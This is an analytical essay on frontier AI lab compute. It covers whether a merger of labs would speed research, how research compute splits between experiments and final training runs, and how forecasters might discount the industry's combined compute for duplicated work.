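Cunningham and colleagues list human labour and data as possible limits alongside compute. A merger would also pool the labs' staff and data, but 3.5 times as many chips would help much less if the main shortage were good researchers.

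Splitting compute does the most harm if researchers can learn what they need only from very large experiments. Suppose there are ten promising methods to try, and five labs each have enough research compute for two full-scale tests a year. A pooled project could test all ten methods in a year. Separate labs could do so only if they all chose different methods, and if they all chose the same two, they would test only two between them. But if a test using a thousandth of the compute were just as informative, each lab could run 2,000 a year, and a merger would add little.

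*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research staff and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a lab that is short of compute can largely make up for it with more research staff. If σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra staff achieve nothing without extra compute.

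They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. In that case,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is average pay and r is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that staff can replace compute fairly easily.

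A second version of the model replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its best models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of staff because AI models grew so quickly. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so the number of large experiments a lab can run would severely limit its progress.

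The second estimate is weak because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so their data cannot show what happens when a lab runs more of them. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the result badly wrong. The ratio also fits poorly with later evidence that final training runs use the smaller part of research compute. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

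Even if large experiments are the bottleneck, a pooled project could not both run more of them and train much larger models. With 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute, it could run 3.5 times as many full-scale tests on models of today's size. But if it used 3.5 times as much compute to train each model, it could run no more full-scale tests than OpenAI does now.

The field's history is an argument against the bottleneck, because methods have kept improving even though each lab could run few tests near the size of its best model. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the world's stock of AI compute. If the stock tripled each year for five years while the runs kept growing at that pace, the number of frontier-sized runs the world could perform at once would fall by 76% to 92%.

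But a lab can keep learning from fairly large tests if its experiment budget grows along with its training runs. For example, it could run 500 tests, each a thousandth the size of the final run, for half the cost of that run, and do the same for the next, larger model. OpenAI's compute has grown almost as fast as the largest runs, so its capacity for large tests may hardly have fallen. Research has advanced without more full-scale tests per lab, but several times as many could still help, especially for methods such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

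### Whether one project could use all the chips

The labs use different kinds of chips in different places. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at one campus in Indiana, and it rented Google and Nvidia chips elsewhere. Most of SpaceXAI's compute was in Memphis, Tennessee. Software that runs well on one type of chip often needs a lot of work to run well on another, and a single training run is harder to manage across distant sites because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

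A pooled project would find it easier to run separate experiments at each site than to combine all its chips for one enormous training run. The easiest gain from a merger would therefore be a wider range of medium-sized experiments. Separate labs could also get most of that gain by dividing the experiments among themselves and sharing the results.

The 3.5-fold figure also includes inference for customers, so the project would have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute only if the other labs had devoted the same share of their compute to research as OpenAI. The project could move more chips to research by turning customers away, but it would lose revenue that could pay for new chips.

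### Bureaucracy and the quality of the best lab

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the American labs merged, or if all but the leading one closed. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the analysis, expect combined compute to speed up research, but more bureaucracy and less innovation to slow it down. They think China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. They do not quantify these effects and consider the overall result unclear.

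They are a little more confident that a merger would be bad for other reasons. A single project would have fewer outsiders able to expose misconduct, closer ties to the government, and less reason to sell its best models widely. Their best guess is that the harm from this concentration of power would outweigh the benefits of merging, though they are very uncertain.

Some readers who commented on the analysis made a stronger claim, that a merger would slow AI research considerably. One drew a comparison with nuclear fusion, saying that many groups were trying different reactor designs in the 1960s, until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, and that funding probably became concentrated because fusion was difficult. The history of fusion can't settle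 the matter, because nobody knows how well the neglected designs would have worked with more money.

Another reader objected that a merger would put all the work under one management. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, which results to trust and how to fix a failing training run. When several labs compete, the best-run one can pull ahead. A merged project would have only one management team, which might not be the best of the five.

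In a rough calculation with a returns exponent of 0.4, a merged project with 3.5 times OpenAI's research effort would initially advance 1.65 times as fast as OpenAI would in isolation. Worse management would cancel that gain if it made research 39% less productive. With an exponent of 0.8, it would take a 63% loss of productivity. A smaller loss could cancel the gain in practice, because OpenAI already learns a lot from its rivals and a merger would therefore add less than these figures imply.

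One reader suggested, however, that a lone project could charge customers more and pay researchers less, since neither would have an alternative, and spend the extra money on faster development. But it might equally keep the money or work more slowly, because it would have no rival to beat.

### Proposals for a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a pooled project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

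Members would ban frontier training outside the project. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. If training runs grow fourfold a year, that is 9 to 20 months of growth. The five labs' combined compute would be enough for a run three times as large if the project could use it all efficiently. A run ten times as large would need about three times as many chips or a much longer training period.

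The project's main purpose is to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments, rather than to make discovery cheaper. The proposal's author would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for that control. Someone who shares this aim could support the project even if it wasted money. The author also expects more bureaucracy than in a purely American government project and less innovation than among private companies, and supports the idea only tentatively.

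Hiring several companies would preserve some variety, but the members would still decide which companies got the compute. The effect on innovation would depend largely on whether a company that disagreed with the project's leaders could continue its own line of research. The ban on outside training would prevent it from doing so independently.

### What happened when chipmakers shared research

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed Sematech, a consortium to improve how they manufactured chips. The government paid roughly half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent staff to Sematech's site in Texas for 6 to 30 months. They continued to design and sell their own chips and to do most of their research separately.

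*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examined whether the Sematech consortium reduced duplicated research. If it did, members should have been able to spend less for the same results. If it mainly led them to pay for research that benefits the whole industry, their spending should have risen. The study used company accounts from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales at 71 companies, including six members, adjusting for each company's usual level of spending, its age and industry-wide changes.

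Membership was associated with a reduction of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. For 1991, this implied that members spent about $300 million less than they otherwise would have, reducing the research spending of all the companies studied by 9%. Members' average share rose after 1987, from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales, but it rose much more at other companies, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimated saving therefore depends on whether members' share would have risen similarly if they had not joined.

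If the estimate is right, members cut their separate research by about $400 million, because the $300 million is the net reduction after counting the roughly $100 million they paid into the consortium. Each dollar of joint research would have replaced about two dollars of separate research. If all 14 members had previously been doing the same work, each dollar would have replaced 14 dollars. Either the members' research overlapped much less than that, or the joint research was a poor substitute for their own.

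When Flamm and Wang repeated the study in *SEMATECH Revisited*, they found serious errors. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. One estimate, printed as −1.04 percentage points, should have been −0.01. The effect remained at about −1.5 points when larger companies counted for more, but disappeared when all companies counted equally. With more companies and data up to 1998, the weighted estimates were still negative, but a method that corrects for a known bias gave results too imprecise to establish any effect.

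Sematech's members evidently found it useful, because they kept paying for it after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. But three companies had left by 1993, complaining that it had moved from developing manufacturing methods to giving money to equipment suppliers. Some smaller chipmakers said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers. Sematech is modest evidence that rivals can save money by sharing some of their research. Its members never stopped competing, though, so their experience is a poor guide to what a full merger would do.

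Research on Japanese consortia helps explain when such sharing works. The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara compared companies' patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after they took part in government-sponsored consortia. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another and when the research was basic. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when members competed directly for customers. Frontier AI labs have a lot to learn from one another, but they are also close competitors, and much of their research soon ends up in products.

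### Arrangements short of a merger

If the labs stayed separate but shared their results, the main difficulty would be getting each one to contribute. In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, a joint research venture produces the least when each member chooses its own contribution, and the most when members agree on their contributions. Sematech dealt with this by charging compulsory fees. A fee is easier to enforce than a duty to report failed experiments, because outsiders can't easily tell what a lab has left out.

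Sematech also tried to reward its members with early access to its findings, which it at first licensed only to them for two years. AI labs could instead publish after a delay, but the delay would have to be short. If rivals usually match a result within four to six months, publishing a failure after a year will save them very little. But a lab that publishes immediately gives up any advantage it gained from knowing what to avoid.

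Joint research can also make new projects worthwhile. Suppose two labs each need $300 million of preliminary work before spending $200 million on a product that would earn $450 million. Separately, each would lose $50 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work equally, each spends $350 million and makes a profit of $100 million. Total research spending rises from nothing to $700 million, even though the labs duplicate none of the preliminary work. A consortium can therefore be working even when research budgets rise.

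Suitable joint projects for AI labs might include safety tests, training software and better ways to use small experiments to predict how large models will perform. Like Sematech's manufacturing research, this work would be useful to members even if they made different products. American law also restricts joint research less than monopoly, because Congress loosened the antitrust rules for research ventures in 1984.

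Forethought suggests a more ambitious option, in which one central project would control only the first stage of training. It would test its models for safety, then share them with private companies that develop and sell their own versions. The companies would no longer pay for several similar base models, and they could still disagree about what to do with the shared one. But more than half of American labs' compute now goes to reinforcement learning and related methods. If the companies did this later training separately, most of the present compute could still go to overlapping work.

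Forethought also suggests requiring the leading lab to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, those models would be about 11 months behind. They would help labs that had fallen far behind, but not the other leading labs, whose own models are already better.

Rivals can also rent compute to each other without sharing any research. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips. That would have increased Anthropic's December 2025 compute by a quarter, about as much as it would grow in two months if it quadrupled every year. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although all three develop models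 that compete with its own.

Renting chips lets a lab with promising research use chips it values more than their owner does, and nobody has to decide which lab's managers should run a merged project. It doesn't directly stop two labs from running the same experiment. The lab willing to pay the most may also be the one with the most customers rather than the best ideas. The owner can refuse to renew the contract if it needs the chips for its own research or if the tenant becomes too strong a competitor.

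A formal merger would add less if rentals and new data centres keep concentrating compute in a few labs. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to gain a larger share of the world's compute over the next few years. If one lab had half of the five labs' total, merging with the other four would double its compute. That equals six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, whereas merging at the end of 2025 would have given OpenAI the equivalent of 11 months.

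## Largest training run, one lab's total or the whole industry: what to count

At the end of 2025, the world had 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute. The five labs with the most compute had about 6.1 million, probably less than half. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI, the labs' research compute was about 3 million. Final training runs may have taken 10% to 23% of that, or 300,000 to 700,000. The estimates for research and final runs are rough because they apply the spending of a few companies to all five labs. Even so, the largest number a forecaster could reasonably choose is more than 15 times the smallest.

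### Four measures

The largest training run is the greatest number of operations that any lab has used to train one model. Together with algorithmic efficiency, it is the best guide to how capable the next models will be. It leaves out experiments, so it doesn't help predict how fast methods will improve. Outsiders also have limited data on closed models after early 2025. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer, SpaceXAI, had the least compute of the five labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed about two weeks for a run of that size if it could have used all its chips together at a quarter of their 16-bit peak speed. Rivals may well have done a larger run without disclosing it.

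One lab's research compute covers its experiments, its final training runs and the inference its researchers use. It indicates how many ideas the lab can test and whether it is likely to gain on its rivals. A forecaster who looks only at this number will miss what the lab learns from others. The number can also change quickly, since a lab can move chips from serving customers to research. It can't move all of them, because cloud companies run some of its models on capacity that the lab may not control, as Epoch AI points out.

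The frontier labs' combined compute is more useful for predicting how fast the whole field finds better methods, as long as findings spread between labs. The total overstates research compute if it includes the chips that serve customers. It also counts repeated experiments in full, so a forecaster has to reduce it to account for the duplication. The usual five-lab total leaves out Chinese labs, whose published methods the American labs read.

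The world's stock of AI chips limits how much compute any lab could rent or buy, and it helps predict how widely people could use AI. One estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* is that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The world's stock is far too broad a measure of frontier research, since Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025.

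### What adds up across labs

The final runs of different labs do not add up. If two labs each train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the world has two models of that size, and neither is as good as one trained with 10²⁷. Discoveries can add up, because a lab that learns a rival's method can use it alongside its own. In a simple form, the frontier is

E = max(C₁ × A₁, C₂ × A₂, …)

where C is the compute in a lab's final run, A is its algorithmic efficiency, and E is the effective compute behind the best model. Another lab's C has no effect on E unless that lab takes the lead. Its research can raise everyone's A.

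Suppose five labs each train a model with 100 units of compute, and each has found a different method that raises efficiency by 20%. If they keep their methods secret, each model has an effective compute of 120. If they share the methods and the gains multiply, each model has an effective compute of 100 × 1.2⁵, or about 249. Sharing would gain them nothing if they had all found the same method. The five runs add up to 500 units whether or not the labs share, but no single model is trained with that much compute.

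One exception to the rule about final runs is that more runs give the industry more chances of a lucky one. If luck typically makes a run 1.5 times more or less efficient (one standard deviation), the best of five will be about 1.6 times as efficient as an average run. That is far less than the fivefold gain a forecaster would assume by adding the runs together.

A final run is also an experiment, since it shows whether a method that worked in small tests still works at full scale. That knowledge can spread to other labs, but the first run to use the method may provide much of it.

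Distillation is a third exception. A follower that trains on answers from a leader's model benefits from the leader's final run, so its own model can be better than you'd expect from its compute. This does little to advance the frontier, however.

### Inference that produces training data

Inference for customers belongs in neither sum, because answering a customer's question doesn't make the model more capable and doesn't usually teach the lab anything about how to build the next one. However, some inference produces training data, and the counting rule has to cover it.

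Reinforcement learning is the most important case. During this training, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which is the same kind of computation as serving customers, so a forecaster who excluded everything that looks like inference would exclude much of the training. It is better to classify computation by purpose than by type, and to count it as research if the lab would have run it without any customers.

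By that test, synthetic data counts too, as does the work of the AI agents that write code for a lab's researchers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth can't last, but internal inference could become a large part of research compute before the growth slows.

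Customers' conversations are harder to classify. Suppose a lab serves a trillion tokens to customers and later trains on the most useful 10 billion. It would have served the whole trillion anyway, so counting all of it as research would be wrong. The lab could reasonably count what it would have needed to produce similar data itself, which is about 1% of the total if it could have produced that data without much waste.

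One lab's customer inference sometimes produces another lab's training data, as with the roughly 130 billion tokens that MiniMax allegedly collected from Claude. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter. If the Claude models had 100 billion active parameters, a figure assumed only for this example, these tokens took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Leaving them out hardly changes the research total, though the data may have been worth far more to MiniMax than one would guess from the compute used to generate it.

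### How much research compute goes to final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how labs divide their research compute. It compares an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI with figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in January 2026.

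| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the rest went to compute for experiments. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either Chinese company, but final training runs made up less than half of research spending at all three.

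The Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of operations:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The researchers assumed that ordinary training has a utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves) of 15% to 35%, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10²⁴ operations on H800 chips would then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 combinations from ranges like these to estimate the uncertainty in the totals. They also matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because labs pay for research before they release the resulting model.

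Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If the lower range is right, the same number of operations costs more, and final runs take a larger share.

MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing services from other companies but not its own hardware, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%.

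All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. Labs keep their chips busier during a final run than during experiments, when chips often sit idle until someone fixes a failed job or starts the next test. If a lab spends 10% of its research budget on final runs, and those runs use the chips twice as efficiently as experiments, they account for about 18% of the operations.

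### Why followers might spend more on final runs

A lab at the frontier has to test many ideas to find a few that work. A follower that learns from the leader's results should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final training runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction, especially if it distilled Claude on the scale Anthropic alleges. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide uncertainty about each.

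The comparison has other problems. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, and labs have since moved much of their compute to reinforcement learning. The three companies also sell different products, and excluding MiniMax's video models removes most of the gap between it and the others. A small company might also have a high share because its budget is small. If a competitive model costs at least $30 million to train, a lab with $140 million has to spend more than a fifth of its budget on one run, whether or not it copies anyone. To separate these explanations, researchers would need figures from more companies for the same year, preferably broken down by type of model.

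### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which American companies file before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Tom's Hardware reported from the filing that $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers.

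| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times | Filing |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 times | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4 times | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 times | Press estimate |

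By this estimate, at least 66% of the compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. This category is broader than research, since it would include staff's use of Claude for office work. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared resource and doesn't explain how it divides the cost between research and customers. If a chip did both kinds of work in the same day, an outsider can't check whether Anthropic assigned its cost correctly.

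The filing also gives a reason to doubt Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, which Epoch calls somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. Epoch estimated $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, a total of $6.8 billion, but a draft of the prospectus put the year's spending on computing capacity at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Research took between 56% and 63% of the $7.3 billion, depending on how much of the $0.5 billion difference went to it.

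If Anthropic splits its research compute as the other three companies did, its final training runs in the first half of 2026 cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion, or only 6% to 15% of its compute spending. Anthropic has not published its split, and the actual share could easily be outside this range.

### How fast each measure grows

The measures also grow at different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
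|---|---|---|
| Operations in frontier training runs | 5 times (90% interval 4–6) | Since 2020 |
| Combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.9 times | During 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | Estimate of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | Estimate of November 2026 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| World's stock of AI compute | 3 times | During 2025 |
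| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |

All the rates come from Epoch AI or follow from its figures. The combined rate for the two labs is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's end-of-2024 compute from spending and its end-of-2025 compute mainly from power capacity.

Computing power grows faster than spending because AI chips become more cost-effective, by about 30% each year, Epoch AI estimates. A lab that quadruples its spending in a year therefore gets about 5.2 times the computing power, and one that triples it gets about 3.9 times. This would explain how OpenAI's spending could grow threefold a year while its computing power grew about fourfold.

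The growth of the world's stock will probably slow a little even if chip sales keep rising at the same rate, because when sales grow 2.5 times a year, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the first wave of demand for chatbots. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

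A lab's total compute can also grow much faster or slower than the part it uses for research. OpenAI's reported cloud spending grew by a factor of 2.4, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If about $5 billion of the 2024 spending and half of the 2025 spending went to research, research spending grew by a factor of only 1.6, while inference spending grew by a factor of about 4.5. At Anthropic, research spending grew roughly twice as fast as the cost of serving customers between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Using total spending to measure research growth would therefore overestimate it at OpenAI and underestimate it at Anthropic.

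Even the chips' rated speed can be a poor measure of how much work AI systems can do. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so an H100-equivalent bought today may run more agents than one bought a year ago.

### How the choice changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that some level of capability requires 100 times as much compute as the labs used at the end of 2026. If the relevant measure of compute grows fivefold a year, AI reaches that level in November 2029. At fourfold growth it gets there in spring 2030, at threefold growth in early 2031, and at 2.5-fold growth in January 2032, more than two years after the earliest date.

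A careful forecaster would avoid most of this difference by fitting the chosen measure to past progress. Suppose that each year a capability index rose by 15 points, the labs' compute quadrupled, and the world's stock of compute tripled. One forecaster could count each fourfold increase in the labs' compute as worth 15 points, and another could do the same for each threefold increase in the world's stock. Their predictions will match as long as both trends continue.

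The predictions diverge when one trend changes, as will happen once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. They have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Soon after that, their compute can grow no faster than the stock. The forecaster who relied on the labs' compute would then expect 12 points a year, while the one who relied on the stock would still expect 15.

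For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute at that stage, world spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Slower growth in spending would not stop progress, since even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

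A forecaster who tracks only the largest training run could miss a slowdown in a lab's compute growth. Suppose final runs take 10% of a lab's research compute, and that compute starts to grow threefold a year instead of fivefold. The lab could keep increasing its runs fivefold by giving them a larger share each year, which would reach 46% after three years. The runs would seem to be on trend, but experiment compute would have grown 16-fold instead of the 27-fold it would have grown if the runs' share had stayed at 10%, and methods would probably improve more slowly as a result.

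Training runs face a separate limit if they have to fit into one data centre. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. If the computing used in training runs grew fivefold a year at the same chip efficiency, runs would go from taking three months to taking seven within two years. Labs could avoid this by spreading runs across several sites, though that makes them harder to manage.

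A forecast therefore needs at least two of the measures. The size of the largest run, projected separately, gives C in the equation above, and the research compute of all the labs whose findings spread helps predict A. If runs grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, effective compute grows 15-fold. If efficiency only doubled because labs ran fewer experiments, effective compute would grow 10-fold, even with runs still growing fivefold.

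## How to discount the industry's compute for redundancy

To predict how fast methods will improve, a forecaster needs the labs' combined research compute, minus whatever they duplicate or never share. The following formula makes that subtraction from the position of one lab, the leader:

effective research input = L + s × R

L is the leader's own research compute, R is the combined research compute of its rivals, and s is the share of the rivals' work that helps the leader. That share depends on two others:

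s = share of rivals' work that is new × share of the new work that reaches the leader in time

If half of the rivals' work is new and half of that reaches the leader in time, s is 0.25. The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has measured s for AI labs, and a single number can't capture all the ways labs learn from each other.

If s is 0, all of the rivals' work either repeats what the leader already knows or is kept from it, so the forecaster should count only the leader's compute. If s is 1, all of the rivals' work is new and reaches the leader at once, so the forecaster should count every lab's compute in full, as if the labs were a single project with no duplicated work.

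The December 2025 estimates by Epoch AI can stand in for research compute in an example, although they include inference for customers. OpenAI had the highest estimate, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the other four labs had 4.38 million between them. With s at 0.25, OpenAI's effective research input was

1.74 + 0.25 × 4.38 = 2.84 million

This is 1.6 times OpenAI's own compute and 46% of the five labs' total of 6.13 million.

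The discount can also be expressed as a delay. If all the labs' compute grows fourfold a year, the effective input reaches any given level later than the full total does, by

ln(6.13 / 2.84) / ln(4) = 0.55 years

or about seven months. The delay is longer if s is smaller or compute grows more slowly.

| s | Effective input (million H100-equivalents) | Share of the total | Delay at fourfold growth (months) | Delay at threefold growth (months) | Delay at twofold growth (months) |
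|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74 | 28% | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 36% | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 2.84 | 46% | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 3.94 | 64% | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 5.03 | 82% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6.13 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same s, the formula gives SpaceXAI, which had 0.62 million H100-equivalents of its own, an effective input of 1.99 million. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI but only 1.4 times the effective input. The true difference in effective input may be even smaller, because a lab that is behind has more to learn from the others. This may be one reason labs with very different amounts of compute can release models of similar ability.

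### How large s might be

Delay alone lowers s. If rivals' findings take six months to reach the leader, then at fourfold annual growth, the leader is learning today from work its rivals did when they had half as much compute. Even if all of that work was new and none of it stayed secret, s would be only 0.5. The maximum would be 0.63 with a four-month delay and 0.25 with a one-year delay.

Open models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which would put the upper limit on s between 0.45 and 0.63. That lag is only a rough guide, because it measures how long followers take to match the leader. The leader might learn from its followers faster, since it has more staff to study their work, or more slowly, if it follows that work less closely.

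The share of rivals' work that is new is much harder to estimate, and some findings never leave the lab that made them. With a six-month delay, s would be 0.25 if half of the rivals' work were new and all of the new work eventually leaked. If a third of the new findings never leaked, s would be 0.17.

The same delay also matters less when compute grows more slowly. If growth fell to twofold a year, rivals would have had 71% of their present compute six months ago, instead of half. With no change in secrecy or duplication, s would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. This would give the leader's effective input a one-time increase of about 16%, slightly offsetting the slowdown.

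Better data on the labs' inputs would at least replace the stand-in for research compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how many researchers they employ and how they divide their compute. It also suggests that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. These totals would help to estimate L + R, but not s.

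### Why a constant discount leaves the growth rate alone

Suppose every lab's compute quadruples in a year and s stays at 0.25. The five labs' total then rises from 6.13 million to 24.5 million, and OpenAI's effective input rises from 2.84 million to 11.4 million. The discount reduces the amount of research input but doesn't change its growth rate.

The same thing happens in the Jones equation. If the effective input is always 46% of the total, T, the equation contains

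(0.46 × T)^λ = 0.46^λ × T^λ

and the fixed number 0.46^λ can be combined with δ, the constant that sets the overall speed of research. Forecasters choose δ so that the equation reproduces past progress. One who counts the whole industry will choose a smaller δ than one who counts 46% of it, and they will make identical predictions.

A forecaster who extends a past trend in AI progress has already allowed for duplication, because the labs made that progress while repeating each other's work and keeping findings secret.

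The seven-month delay matters only if the forecaster compares the labs' input with a requirement that wasn't estimated from the labs' own history. For example, an analyst might estimate that a single well-run project would need 10 million H100-equivalents of research compute to solve some problem. At fourfold growth, the labs' total would pass that level about four months after December 2025, but OpenAI's effective input would take about 11 months.

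### Discounting twice

The returns exponent, λ, can already account for duplication, depending on the data used to estimate it. If an analyst compares the whole industry's effort with its progress, duplicated work lowers the measured returns. Subtracting that work from the industry's effort as well would count the duplication twice.

Discounting compute for redundancy without refitting δ counts the redundancy twice. Suppose a forecaster fits the Jones equation to the industry's total compute, with a λ of 0.6, and finds that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The forecaster then judges 54% of the compute redundant and replaces 6.13 million with 2.84 million, but leaves δ unchanged. The predicted growth rate falls to 63% of its previous value, so efficiency would only double each year, even though the labs achieved the threefold growth with exactly this much redundancy.

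Refitting δ would correct that mistake, but another can remain if duplication increases as the industry grows. Suppose a 1% rise in total effort produces 0.8% more new work, and a 1% rise in new work makes discovery 0.75% faster. An analyst using industry data would estimate λ at 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, which already accounts for duplication. If a forecaster then applied the 0.8 again, the exponent would fall to 0.48. The forecaster would predict that a tenfold increase in effort makes discovery about three times as fast, when it should make it about four times as fast.

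A forecaster who applies an estimate from inside one lab to the whole industry still needs to discount for duplication between labs. Data from several labs aren't necessarily enough to estimate that discount. Whitfill and Wu, for example, used figures from four companies but compared each company's staff with its own compute, which doesn't show how often the companies repeated each other's work.

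Tadepalli measures research input by the number of people working at AI labs, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. Excluding a fixed share of those people as redundant would not change that growth rate, so it would not change the paper's estimate of returns.

### When the discount changes a forecast

The effective input can be written as a share of the labs' total compute, T, where ℓ is the leader's part of that total:

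effective research input = T × [ℓ + s × (1 − ℓ)]

As long as the part in square brackets stays constant, the effective input grows at the same rate as T. A forecaster needs the discount when ℓ or s changes.

Growing secrecy would reduce s. Suppose it fell from 0.25 to 0.1 during a year in which every lab's compute quadrupled. OpenAI's effective input would grow 3.1-fold instead of fourfold. If secrecy then stopped increasing, growth would return to fourfold, but the labs would stay about two months behind where they would otherwise have been.

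A new lab adds less to effective input than to total compute. A sixth lab the size of SpaceXAI would have increased the industry's compute by 10% and OpenAI's effective input by 5%, provided it brought its own chips and staff. If it recruited OpenAI's best researchers, OpenAI's effective input could fall.

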